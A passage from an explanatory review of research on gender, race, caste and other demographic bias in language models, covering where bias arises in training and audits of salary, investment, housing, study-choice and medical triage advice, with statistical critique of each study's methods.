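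The post-training data does not clearly explain why the models over-represent women. In the example conversations for OLMo 7B, 61% of the gendered mentions near occupations were male, which is more balanced than Dolma but still favors men. Thaler and colleagues suspect that the preference data contributed, because the rejected answers leaned further toward men than the accepted ones, so training may have steered the model away from writing about men. The example conversations for OLMo 3 contained 7.7% more female words than male ones, but Gadhia and colleagues consider this surplus too small to explain the shift toward women. In the same conversations, most of the 15 occupations appeared mainly with men.

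Yahia and colleagues, by contrast, found that post-training changed little. OLMo 2 1B's score on the gender pairs stayed between 61% and 67% from the end of pre-training to the finished assistant. In three small models, they also scrambled the internal signal for the word that names the group, such as "Italy" in a sentence about lazy or diligent people, to disrupt the stereotyped preference. They then restored the signal at one point at a time to see where the preference came back. The same points mattered before and after post-training, and signals copied from the base model into the assistant worked about as well as the assistant's own.

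The studies may disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a base model writes stories in which 80% of nurses and 20% of engineers are women. Multiplying the odds that a character is a woman by 3.14 for both jobs raises those shares to 93% and 44%. Someone who counts the women in the stories sees their average share rise from 50% to 68%. But the association between job and gender is as strong as before, because the odds that a nurse is a woman are still 16 times the odds for an engineer. Sentence pairs mostly test that association, so their scores could stay the same.

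The results for particular occupations fit this explanation. In OLMo 7B, post-training raised women's share in the sciences to 52 points above their share in the training text, but in construction to only 10 points above. Gadhia and colleagues also found that the base model's occupational stereotypes persisted while the overall share of women rose.

Post-training can even introduce a difference between stories about men and stories about women. When Gadhia and colleagues stated the worker's gender, the stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's after every stage of post-training. The stories about women were slightly more varied after the first stage, but did not differ significantly from the base model's after the later stages.

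### Does bias have to be corrected in pre-training?

Yahia and colleagues report that bias appears early in their models and persists through every later stage, so they argue that developers should intervene while the model is first learning.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, provide some evidence that a model's biases come more from pre-training than from later training. They trained each of two base models on the example conversations meant for the other, as well as on its own, and measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Models that shared their pre-training had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their later training. However, most of the biases tested were errors of reasoning, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, and social stereotypes were a small part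 of the test.

There is good evidence that bias begins in pre-training, but pre-training may not be the best place to correct it. None of the source removals that Yahia and colleagues tested reliably lowered the overall scores, and keeping only the top 10% of two collections, as ranked by the quality filter, raised three of the four scores. But nobody designed those mixes of text to reduce bias, so we can infer little from their weak effects about a targeted change, such as rewriting passages so that men and women appear equally often in each occupation.

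Later training can still be useful when an association persists inside the model, because users are affected by what the model writes. Post-training greatly changed how often OLMo 7B and OLMo 3 wrote about women, apparently without anyone intending it. A deliberate correction at that stage could therefore help, but it might cover only the situations in the training examples, and the stereotype could return elsewhere. Direct tests of the remedies are needed to find out which method works best for advice.

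### From small open models to commercial advisers

All the studies that trace bias from known training text to a model's behaviour use open models that are small by current standards. The largest model in the study by Yahia and colleagues has 13 billion parameters, and the OLMo models in the other two studies have about 7 billion. Larger models might handle stereotypes differently, and their developers may put more effort into correcting them.

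None of the tests involved asking a model what someone should do, so they also do not show whether bias scores predict the advice that users get. Yahia and colleagues tried a benchmark called BBQ, in which the model answers questions about people and the right answer is often that there is not enough information. The smaller models tended to pick the same answer letter regardless of the question, which could make them look unbiased, so the researchers relied mainly on sentence pairs. Thaler and colleagues and Gadhia and colleagues used texts about occupations.

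The CVs written by ChatGPT are the closest example here of a commercial adviser's output, and they show the same age pattern that Guilbeault and colleagues found online. But OpenAI does not publish ChatGPT's training text, so outsiders cannot count the word pairings in it or compare it with the output, as Thaler and colleagues did for OLMo.

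## Does advice about work and money depend on who is asking?

Tests using sentence pairs and stories about nurses show which stereotypes a model has learned. Finding out whether those stereotypes affect its advice requires asking it for advice, which Born and colleagues did for job negotiations in two experiments.

The first was exploratory. They modelled the requests on what mid-career and senior professionals had typed into an AI negotiation coach during executive courses at two US universities. Each fictional candidate stated a gender, was 35 or 45 years old, and worked as a marketing manager, an IT manager or a management consultant. The requests gave few other details, which left much of the recommendation up to the model. Across 6,000 answers, the suggested salary was $2,408 higher for men on average, and it was higher for men in all six combinations of age and occupation.

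The researchers registered their hypotheses before the second experiment, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They sent 20,000 requests to each of four models and signalled gender only through first names and pronouns. The range of gaps given earlier comes from this experiment. Llama 3.3 70B had the smallest gap, at $1,594, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest, at $15,915. The pooled average was $5,820, but the researchers gave it little importance because it depends on how heavily each model is weighted.

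Even the larger gaps would be hard to spot from a few answers, because the suggested salaries vary a lot for other reasons. The gaps ranged from 0.14 to 0.56 standard deviations. If the salaries follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man would get a higher figure than a randomly chosen woman about 54% of the time with the smallest gap and 65% with the largest.

The models also suggested wider salary ranges to men. Claude Sonnet 4.6's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women. Born and colleagues read this as encouraging men to consider a broader set of outcomes. Some of the difference may follow from men's higher suggested salaries, since a range of "plus or minus 15%" is wider in dollars when the salary is higher.

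### Different things to ask for

Unequal salary advice is becoming easier to notice because employers increasingly publish pay scales, but advice about what else to negotiate is harder to check. In the first experiment, the researchers extracted every employment term that the model suggested bringing up. Health insurance and retirement benefits came up about equally for both genders. But advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave. Advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement, 64% of those of severance pay and 61% of those of stock options.

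These shares do not show how often a term came up, so a rarely mentioned term can look very lopsided. The second experiment avoided this problem by having each model rank the same 25 terms by priority. The results are odds ratios, where a number above 1 means a term tended to rank higher for women.

| Term | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
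| Reduced hours or part-time work | 1.48 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Severance package | 0.73 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

An odds ratio of 2.32 means that if remote work made the top half of the list for 50% of men, it would do so for about 70% of women. A ratio of 0.61 means that if stock options made the top half for 50% of men, they would do so for about 38% of women. Only one of the 25 terms, wellness programs, showed no significant difference. But with 80,000 answers, even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the sizes of the differences matter more than how many are significant, and Born and colleagues call many of the differences modest.

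### Why the pattern looks like a stereotype

A model could react to names in arbitrary ways unrelated to gender roles. To check this, the researchers asked 500 US adults to rate each of the 25 terms from −10 (strongly associated with a breadwinner) to +10 (strongly associated with a caregiver). They compared those ratings with the difference between the importance the models gave each term for men and for women.

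The more strongly people associated a term with caregiving, the less the models prioritised it for men relative to women. The rank correlation was −0.71, where 0 means no relation and −1 means a perfect inverse one, and the pattern appeared in all four models. Arbitrary reactions to names would be unlikely to match the traditional division between earning and caring so closely, and none of the requests mentioned children, a partner or a wish for shorter hours. With only 25 terms, the estimate is imprecise (the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.86 to −0.45), but even a correlation of −0.45 would be a clear relationship.

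The correlation cannot show whether the stereotype is accurate on average, because a model that had correctly learned women's average preferences would produce much the same ranking. Even if it is, the earlier objection to applying group averages to individuals would still hold.

The correlation also does not show where the pattern came from. The models could have learned it from pre-training text, such as career columns addressed to women, or from raters' preferences in post-training. Born and colleagues think their ratings fit the idea that models tailor advice to what a man or a woman would be expected to like, but say that their study design cannot establish this.

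### Even-handed on facts, uneven on salaries

A developer who tested a model only on factual questions could easily miss this kind of bias. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* tested four models on 1,800 multiple-choice questions in 18 subjects, from chemistry to moral philosophy, and told the model each time that it was, for example, female, Hispanic or a refugee. Of the 720 pairs of identities compared, only five differed significantly in their scores, and only two did after a correction for the number of comparisons.

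The same team then had users with these identities ask what salary to request, repeating each request 30 times. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (27.8%) showed a significant difference, while chance alone would produce about 20. The share ranged from 21% for GPT-4o Mini to 34% for Mixtral 8x22B. Suggested salaries were often lower for women than for men and lower for refugees than for expatriates. In some cases they were also lower for people of colour and Hispanic users.

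The factual test varied the model's identity and the salary test varied the user's, so their results are a little harder to compare. In a third experiment, a user stated a gender, answered a factual question and asked whether the answer was right. Some models accepted women's answers, including wrong ones, significantly more often than men's, and no model showed a significant difference in the other direction. Bias therefore depends on whose identity the test varies as well as on the type of question.

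The salary differences also accumulated when the researchers combined the identities with the highest average suggestions into a male Asian expatriate and those with the lowest into a female Hispanic refugee. The man received significantly higher suggestions in 35 of 40 combinations of model, field and seniority. Because the researchers chose these two personas as extremes, the result is weak evidence about typical users. Few people would mention all three characteristics in one message, but a chatbot with memory could collect them over several conversations.

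### Salary advice in India, and how much of the gap is noise

Most salary audits use American categories. *RupeeBias* (Nair, Talaviya and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 87 ways of describing a user in India. The descriptions cover caste (a hereditary social ranking), religion, region, gender, disability, and whether someone comes from a city or a village. The users are software workers or new graduates who ask about a starting salary, a raise, a counter-offer or a price for freelance work. In one case, a Sikh engineer with eight years' experience has an offer from Google India and asks what counter-offer to make. Every request appears in both English and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English that many Indians use online.

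They measured the gap between two answers as a percentage of the pair's average:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{|S_a-S_b|}{(S_a+S_b)/2}\times 100$$

Here *Sₐ* and *S_b* are the numbers the model gives to two users who differ only in one description. If the model tells one user to ask for 1,000,000 rupees and the other to ask for 1,200,000, the gap is 18.2%. The average gap across all pairs and models was 20.2%. It was lowest for Gemini 3 Flash, at 8.1%, and highest for Sarvam 105B, a model developed in India, at 37.9%.

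It would be a mistake to conclude that some group in India is told to ask for 20% less. The vertical bars in the formula remove the sign, so a difference that favours a Hindu user in one scenario and a Muslim user in the next counts twice instead of cancelling out. Random variation therefore pushes this average up. If answers to one request follow a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*, two of them will differ on average by

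$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}} \approx 1.13\,\sigma$$

An unbiased model whose answers had a standard deviation of 18% would therefore score about 20%. Nair and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which should remove most of the variation between runs. But the model can still be sensitive to wording, and "I am Tamil" and "I am from the Bundelkhand region" differ in wording as well as identity. The 20.2% includes noise from wording and any remaining variation between runs.

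The results for each type of identity suggest that the noise is large. These are the average gaps for five of the models in English, in percent:

| Model | Religion | Caste | Region | Gender | Disability | City or village |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 13.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 11.8 | 12.5 | 12.6 | 11.4 | 12.7 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 28.4 | 29.4 | 30.5 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 31.0 |
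| DeepSeek V3.2 | 27.2 | 27.4 | 26.0 | 27.9 | 28.7 | 23.5 |
| Sarvam 105B | 41.5 | 38.3 | 40.4 | 41.1 | 40.2 | 45.3 |

The size of the gaps varies greatly between models, but within each model it is about the same whether the user mentions a religion, a caste or a gender. Each model's numbers probably move by a typical amount whenever the opening sentence changes, which is a simpler explanation than GPT-5.4-mini, for example, having equally strong prejudices about all three. The city-or-village gap is larger than the others for Gemini 3 Flash, and to a lesser degree for Claude Opus 4.7 and Sarvam 105B, so more of that gap probably reflects the content of the sentence.

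Nair and colleagues also checked whether the same groups consistently came out ahead. They ranked the groups in each scenario and calculated Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if the ranking is always the same and close to 0 if there is no agreement. In English, average *W* ranged from 0.11 for DeepSeek V3.2 to 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.7. Most of the individual results were statistically significant, so the order is not purely random, but it varies a lot between scenarios. It also changed when the researchers reworded the question, and for DeepSeek V3.2 and Sarvam 105B, the rankings under different English wordings were nearly unrelated.

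As in the triage audit, the models with the largest gaps did not have the most consistent bias. Claude Opus 4.7 has an average gap of only 12%, but its rankings are the most consistent of the nine models, especially in Hinglish, where its *W* reached 0.34. Sarvam 105B's numbers are unreliable for everyone.

Two differences were consistent across several models. Users who said they had no disability tended to get higher figures than users who mentioned an intellectual disability. When a freelancer asked what to charge, models often suggested a higher price for a customer from a large city than for one from a village. The city customer would pay more, which some people would consider fair. Gender differences varied in direction between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave women and non-binary people lower figures than the average for all genders, while Kimi K2.5 gave lower figures to men and higher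 ones to non-binary people. The Kimi K2.5 result suggests that the American finding of lower salaries for women may not hold for every model, country and way of stating gender.

### Investment advice

The audits so far use requests written by researchers. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) instead uses requests from 952 US adults, who described their finances in their own words and asked for advice on spending and investing. The researchers sent these requests to GPT-5.2 and used a second model to turn each answer into numbers, such as the share of savings to hold in stock funds.

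Women may get different investment advice because they write different requests or because the model treats them differently. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83% of requests that did not reveal the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. A request that a woman had written could therefore carry a man's label. They then estimated

$$Y = \beta_D\,(\text{written by a woman}) + \beta_S\,(\text{labelled as a woman}) + \text{controls}$$

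where *Y* is the recommended change in the share of savings held in diversified stock funds, and the controls cover age, income and employment. The first effect was −0.96 percentage points and the second −0.54. About two-thirds of the 1.5-point difference thus came from what people wrote, and one-third from the label alone.

The men wrote more about stocks and investment strategies, and the women more about debt and safe places to keep money. An adviser who responds to these concerns is doing what the user asked, so most of this difference is hard to call bias. However, the model may have inferred the writer's gender from subtler signs in the text, in which case some of the two-thirds would be a reaction to gender. Labels for race had no detectable effect.

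When the researchers sent the same request five times, the recommended stock share typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about 12 times the effect of calling the user a woman. No individual could notice a half-point shift amid that much variation. The researchers detected it only because they averaged over a very large number of simulated decisions and, unlike Nair and colleagues, kept the sign of each difference.

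Small, consistent differences in advice can add up over a working life. In a simulation, people who followed the advice given in response to women's requests had $60,000 (4.1%) less at age 60 than those who followed the advice given in response to men's. That gap reflects everything that differed between the requests, so it can't be attributed to the gender label alone. The women's portfolios were also less risky, and some savers would accept a lower expected return in exchange.

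Foltyn and Olsson (2026), in *The Worth of a “Wo”*, found a similar effect in a much larger set of 33 models from five companies. Changing only the word "man" to "woman" in a request lowered the recommended share in stock funds by 1.8 percentage points on average. The gap persisted across companies and across older and newer models. It shrank when the request said more about the investor, but did not disappear. This fits the view that models rely on gender most when they have little other information, and it suggests that audits with sparse requests may overstate the gap for users who explain their situation in detail.

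### When the model guesses how rich the user is

Differences between users can come from a model's assumptions about them. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026), GPT-4o advised fictional Indian users and estimated their wealth, income and savings before and after they followed the advice. The requests did not state these amounts, so the model had to invent them.

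When profiles omitted caste and district, GPT-4o's average starting estimate was 264,700 rupees for men and 165,400 for women, making the men's figure 60% higher. After the advice, it projected 386,900 rupees for men and 263,600 for women. The final gap is 123,300 rupees, but 99,300 of that was already in the starting estimates. The projected gain from the advice was about 24% larger for men than for women, which is a better measure of unequal advice than the final gap.

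The averages also exaggerate what a typical user would see, because a few profiles, mostly of older people, were assumed to have very large fortunes. The median for men rose from 27,000 rupees at the start to 120,000 at the end, and the median for women rose from 25,000 to 100,000.

Mahajan reports that the final gap fell from 47% to 8% when the request named the user's district, and concludes that the model relies on gender more when it lacks geographic information. This may be right, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the profiles also differed in age. Those without districts included people up to 70, for whom the gap was largest, while those with districts all had the same age. Leaving out the older users would by itself have reduced the average gap.

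The evidence on the content of the advice is mixed. When a second model compared the answers given to matched men and women, it judged that women were more often pointed toward saving, community support and work from home, and men toward investing and starting businesses. Human reviewers agreed with 97% of a sample of its judgments. But keyword counts showed little difference in the topics covered. The two results could both be right if the answers cover the same topics with a different emphasis. However, a model that looks for stereotypes in a pair of answers may also find them in chance differences.

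### Where to live and what to study

Estate agents in the United States are not allowed to steer buyers toward neighbourhoods on the basis of race. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models do this by asking seven models to recommend zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York to buyers who described themselves as Black, Hispanic or white. They then checked whether the models favoured areas where more residents shared the buyer's identity.

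In every city, at least one of the seven models steered Black buyers toward areas with more Black residents, and at least one steered white buyers toward areas with more white residents. A single model is enough to produce that result, and the models varied widely. But adding the buyer's preferences, such as a safe area or a short commute, usually increased the number of models that steered. In Foltyn and Olsson's study, by contrast, extra information about investors reduced the gender gap. The kind of information may explain the difference, since a model has less to infer when it is given an investor's age and income than when it has to interpret what a word like "community" means to a Black or a white buyer.

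Results were least consistent for Hispanic buyers, and some models recommended areas with fewer Hispanic residents. Houston was an exception to the usual pattern for Black buyers. A developer that tested its model only in Chicago could not assume the results would hold elsewhere.

A model giving advice on what to study can rely strongly on identity when the request contains little else. *Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested three small open models with requests from final-year students for three universities and master's programmes. The basic request stated the student's gender, nationality and economic class, but not what they had studied. The models tended to suggest social sciences to women, engineering and computer science to men, and gender studies or social work to transgender students. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities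 in the US or UK, although the students came from 40 countries. A human adviser would have first asked what the student had studied. The models have seven or eight billion parameters and are much weaker than current commercial chatbots, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

### From the advice to the pay

These gaps can be compared only loosely with real differences in pay, because the candidates in the negotiation experiments had the same job and qualifications, while national pay gaps also reflect differences in occupation and hours. For India, Nair and colleagues counted any gap above 10% as large, and noted that the documented earnings gaps between men and women and between city and village are larger than that. GPT-5.4's answers differed by more than 10% in about half of all pairs, though noise accounts for some of those. On investment advice, Choukhmane and colleagues point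 out that human advisers also recommend different portfolios to men and women, so the model may be repeating an existing difference.

A lower salary target matters financially only if it leads to lower pay. If a woman accepted a salary $5,820 lower than a man's, the average gap in the second negotiation experiment, and both received 3% annual raises, she would earn about $156,000 less over 20 years. But Born and colleagues did not observe anyone using the advice, and they say that establishing any effect on earnings requires studies of real behaviour over time. A user might ignore the figure, look up the market rate, or apply to an employer who pays everyone the same.

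The tests also simplify how people use a chatbot. Nair and colleagues used single requests with an openly stated identity, so a user had no chance to reply that she cared more about equity than about working from home. Born and colleagues used a limited set of names, all stereotypically white. Other associations of those names are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since the first experiment also found a gap when candidates simply stated their gender. Their requests were in English and about jobs in the United States, where parental leave is often negotiable. In a country where the law guarantees it, the models might give women a different list.

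## Does medical advice depend on who the patient is?

Nobody can say exactly what salary a marketing manager should request, so the salary audits could show that men and women got different figures but not which figure was wrong. But doctors can often agree on how soon a patient with particular symptoms needs care. A medical audit can therefore compare the model's answers with a doctor's judgement as well as with each other.

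Most medical audits test advice to clinicians. The request describes the patient in the third person, as a hospital record would, and the model recommends a test or a diagnosis that a doctor can accept or reject. The doctor is an imperfect safeguard, because she doesn't see what the model would have said about a different patient with the same symptoms. Patients who ask a chatbot themselves don't have that safeguard. They also can't order their own scans, so the advice that matters most to them is whether to stay at home, book an appointment or go to an emergency department.

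### Emergency patients with 32 backgrounds

The largest study, *Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025), tested the kind of advice a clinician would use. It gave nine models 1,000 emergency department cases. Each case appeared with 32 different patient backgrounds and identical clinical details, according to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) from Mount Sinai, which led the study. The models produced more than 1.7 million recommendations on urgency, tests, treatment and mental health evaluation.

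UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, even when these were not clinically necessary. The models were also more likely to recommend CT or MRI scans for high-income patients and no further testing for low-income patients.

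The most striking difference was in mental health. Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reported that the models recommended an assessment for some LGBTQIA+ groups six to seven times as often as was clinically indicated. This figure compares the models' recommendations with what doctors thought necessary, not with the recommendations for other patients. Suppose doctors would assess 5 patients in 100, and a model recommends assessment for 15 in 100 when it knows nothing about their background and for 32 in 100 when it is told they are gay. The rate for gay patients is more than six times the clinical need but only about twice the rate for patients of unstated background, because the model recommends too many assessments for both groups.

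The researchers also tried prompts meant to reduce the bias. According to UCSF, these prompts reduced it in 67% of cases in GPT-4o. This figure does not measure how much bias remained in those cases.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* later applied the test to OpenEvidence, a product for doctors that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of US physicians use daily. It found the same weakness. Across 100 emergency cases and 20 patient labels, OpenEvidence gave consistent advice on urgency, tests and treatment, but its advice on mental health screening differed sharply. One plausible reason is that guidelines give more detail on what to do about chest pain than on when to ask emergency patients about their mental health, so the label has more room to affect the screening advice.

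### A patient's chatbot with no significant bias

ChatGPT Health is a version of ChatGPT that answers health questions from the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, starting two days after OpenAI launched it on January 7, 2026. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without measurements such as blood tests, for a total of 60 cases. The user wrote in the first person, and ChatGPT Health had to give one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

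Each case had 16 versions, which covered every combination of four details. The user was a man or a woman, was Black or of unstated race, did or did not mention a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance or transport, and did or did not say that family or friends had played down the symptoms. This gave 960 answers in total.

Half of the cases were clear, with one correct level of urgency, and half were borderline, with two acceptable levels. In the clear cases where the patient needed a doctor within 48 hours or an emergency visit, the researchers counted under-triage, meaning advice to seek care less urgently than they should. In the borderline cases, they counted how often the advice differed from the model's baseline answer to the same case. The odds ratios in the table compare versions of the same case, and a ratio of 1 means no difference.

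| Change to the request | Under-triage, clear cases | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Shifted advice, borderline cases | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms played down | 17.9% → 13.4% | 0.31 (0.07–1.30) | 3.3% → 13.3% | 11.69 (3.74–36.57) |
| Barrier to care | 17.0% → 14.3% | 0.51 (0.13–1.95) | 7.1% → 9.6% | 1.63 (0.73–3.64) |
| User is Black | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 9.6% → 7.1% | 0.61 (0.27–1.36) |
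| User is a woman | 14.3% → 17.0% | 1.96 (0.51–7.53) | 7.5% → 9.2% | 1.38 (0.63–3.06) |

Only one of the eight effects was statistically significant. When family or friends played down the symptoms, the share of borderline answers that shifted rose fourfold, from 3.3% to 13.3%. The odds ratio of 11.7 is larger because it measures odds within each case, and some cases were much easier to shift than others.

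These remarks made the model's advice less stable without clearly pushing it toward staying at home or toward more urgent care. Of the 40 borderline answers that shifted, with or without a remark, 21 became less urgent and 19 more urgent. Very little of this instability was dangerous, since only 3 of the 480 borderline answers recommended less than the minimum safe level of care.

### Why 960 answers can miss what 1.7 million detect

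The results for race, gender and barriers to care do not show that ChatGPT Health treats everyone equally. An experiment can detect a difference only if it is larger than the variation expected by chance. For two groups of equal size, the margin of error on the difference between two percentages is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the average share in the two groups and *n* is the number of answers in each. Only 224 of the 960 answers were from clear cases urgent enough to count toward under-triage, so *n* is 112 and *p* is about 0.16. The margin is then 9.5 percentage points. The observed gap was 2.7 points, so the true one could be anywhere from about 7 points in Black users' favour to 12 points against them. If the tool really under-triaged 12% of other users and 20% of Black users, an experiment of this size would miss the difference more often than not.

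The study by Omar and colleagues used 1,000 cases and nine models, which would give at least 9,000 answers to each question for each background. By the same formula, the margin falls to about one point. These margins are rough because the formula assumes that answers are independent, and answers to the same case are not. But a ninefold difference in precision is enough to explain why one study could find a gap that the other could not.

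The confidence intervals in the table account for the repeated use of the same cases, and they are wide. If a user of unstated race had a 20% chance of under-triage, an odds ratio of 1.96 would put a Black user's chance at 33%. The interval from 0.51 to 7.53 allows anything from 11% to 65%. In their reply to the journal's reviewers, Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted that the result does not rule out clinically meaningful under-triage of Black patients. Their revised draft still described the tool as showing resistance to the biases found in general-purpose models, a stronger claim than these intervals support.

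The experiment could also reveal less about race than the number of answers suggests, because a patient's race can't make much difference when the model is almost always right or almost always wrong. Of the 35 under-triaged answers, 28 came from a single scenario, a worsening asthma attack, which the model got wrong for nearly everyone. Five came from diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and two from all the other cases.

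The advice did vary in the remaining case, ketoacidosis with blood results. Four of the five users who received wrong answers were Black, according to the supplementary tables from Ramaswamy and colleagues. The other 30 errors divided evenly, 15 to 15, so this one case accounts for the whole racial gap. With eight Black users and eight others, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 28% of the time. This is weak evidence of bias, but also a poor basis for ruling it out. The researchers could have learned more by repeating this case a hundred times than by adding more cases with obvious answers.

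The two studies measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not test homeless, LGBTQIA+ or high-income users, and they scored only urgency, so they could not have found the differences in mental health referrals and scans that stood out in the larger study. They also tested a newer model, which may be less biased.

### When the symptoms fit more than one diagnosis

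Identity made a much larger difference in the ambiguous eating disorder cases described earlier. McCalla and colleagues found that the models diagnosed depression in 24.8% of white patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latine patients with the same symptoms. They describe Black patients as over six times more likely than white patients to receive this diagnosis, but that figure is an odds ratio. The diagnosis was two and a half times as common in Black patients as in white patients. All ten model configurations showed a difference in the same direction.

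Anorexia diagnoses followed a different pattern. The models diagnosed it in 46.4% of Asian patients, 25.4% of white patients and 7.4% of Latine patients. They diagnosed it less often in low-income patients than in high-income ones, consistent with the stereotype of anorexia as an illness of the wealthy. Contrary to stereotype, they also diagnosed it less often in women than in men, though the direction of the gender gap varied between models.

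It is harder to tell which patients the models misdiagnosed. McCalla and colleagues designed the ambiguous cases to be mainly consistent with anorexia. Yet in the example they print, the patient has recently been through a stressful event, has little appetite, has withdrawn from other people and denies being preoccupied with food or weight. This description fits depression at least as well. If depression is the better diagnosis, the bias mostly harmed white patients, especially white women and girls, who were not diagnosed with depression in any of 720 answers. If anorexia is the better diagnosis, Black and Latine patients fared worse, and a depression diagnosis could delay the treatment they need.

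The size of these gaps may not carry over to a conversation with a chatbot. The models had to name a single diagnosis, so a slight preference for depression could remove anorexia from the answer. A chatbot could mention both. The text also described "the presenting client", as a clinician would. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old.

### More referrals can mean better or worse care

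A referral can be harmful, beneficial or neither, depending on whether the patient needs it and what it replaces. Suppose a model refers 10 of 100 straight patients for a mental health assessment and 30 of 100 gay patients with identical symptoms. If doctors would refer 10 from each group, the model refers too many gay patients, and if they would refer 30, it refers too few straight patients. If referring and not referring are both medically acceptable, neither group has received unsafe advice, but the model still treats them differently for no medical reason.

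An unnecessary referral is usually less dangerous than failing to refer someone in an emergency, but it takes time and money, and it can suggest to someone with a physical illness that the problem is in her mind. ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too urgent in 65% of answers to clear cases that needed only monitoring at home. The same advice can harm some users more than others. An insured user might lose an afternoon to an appointment she didn't need, while an uninsured one might also get a large bill.

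*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025) reports 136,000 answers that ten models gave about 100 patients with digestive complaints. The main differences were in mental health referrals. Compared with patients whose background was not given, the odds of a referral were 1.63 times as high for Black homeless patients, 1.50 times for Black transgender women and 1.49 times for low-income patients. If the models referred 20% of patients with no stated background, odds 1.5 times as high would mean referring about 27%. Three of the five authors also worked on the larger emergency study, so the two results are not fully independent.

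It is debatable whether these extra referrals are harmful. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so a doctor might reasonably ask about it even when the complaint is stomach pain. It would be harmful if the model recommended a psychological assessment instead of an endoscopy, a camera examination of the gut. Levartovsky and colleagues asked about endoscopy and mental health in separate requests, so a model could recommend both. Their results show extra referrals, but they don't show that patients missed an endoscopy because of them.

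A referral can also mean sending a patient away. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (2025), Liu, Zheng and colleagues tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 cases and collected 45,600 answers about diagnosis and treatment. The models recommended moving patients to another health facility 4.5 percentage points more often for uninsured patients. The gap was about one point for ethnic minorities and for people on low incomes. Unlike Omar and colleagues, the researchers found no significant differences in recommendations for scans.

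Liu and colleagues interpret the extra transfers as potential refusals to treat, because uninsured patients are less likely to be able to pay. They contrast this with GPT-4, which in earlier research tended to refer patients to specialists or higher-level hospitals. Their interpretation is plausible, but the transfer rate alone can't establish it, because patients could also be transferred to a cheaper or better-equipped hospital. Most of the insurance gap came from Qwen, so it shouldn't be treated as a general feature of Chinese models.

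### What a doctor's answer adds

A clinical reference standard, which is an agreed correct answer or range of answers for each case, lets an auditor tell which group received worse advice. In a case of anxiety with panic attacks, the diagnosis that experts considered most likely appeared in Qwen's top three for 98.3% of patients with only primary education, but for 30.8% of university graduates. Without the experts' judgment, an auditor could see that the diagnoses differed but not that the model tended to miss the right one for graduates. Across all 19 cases, however, Liu and colleagues found no group that consistently received worse diagnoses.

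A reference standard can also expose bad advice that everyone receives equally. ChatGPT Health told users to wait in 28 of 32 answers about the asthma attack. The model recognised textbook emergencies, and in a later test it gave the right advice in all 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta. For a user with worsening asthma, being wrongly told to wait was a greater danger than any difference by race or gender that the study detected.

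The quality of the standard depends on the doctors and guidelines behind it. For ChatGPT Health, three doctors separately assigned the levels of urgency, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. Their agreement was very high, at 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls the doctors independent, but all three were study authors. High agreement also does not rule out a shared mistake or a bias in the guidelines.

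Using a single correct answer for each case also assumes that the patient's circumstances should not affect the advice. That is reasonable for urgency but not for where to find care, as in the earlier example of chest pain. The researchers scored only the model's choice among four levels of urgency, so including or omitting helpful advice on cost or transport would not have changed its score.

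## Do the differences found in tests reach real users?

Most audits so far put a cue to the user's identity in the request itself, as a name, a label or a sentence such as "I am a woman". Many real users never say who they are, and leave only implicit cues in how they write or what they talked about earlier.

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, tested this with real conversations. They used the public PRISM dataset, which contains 8,011 chats between 1,396 people and 21 language models, along with each person's age, gender, ethnicity and religion. They added the same question, word for word, to the end of each chat, as if the person had gone on to ask it, and gave the whole text to two open models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B.

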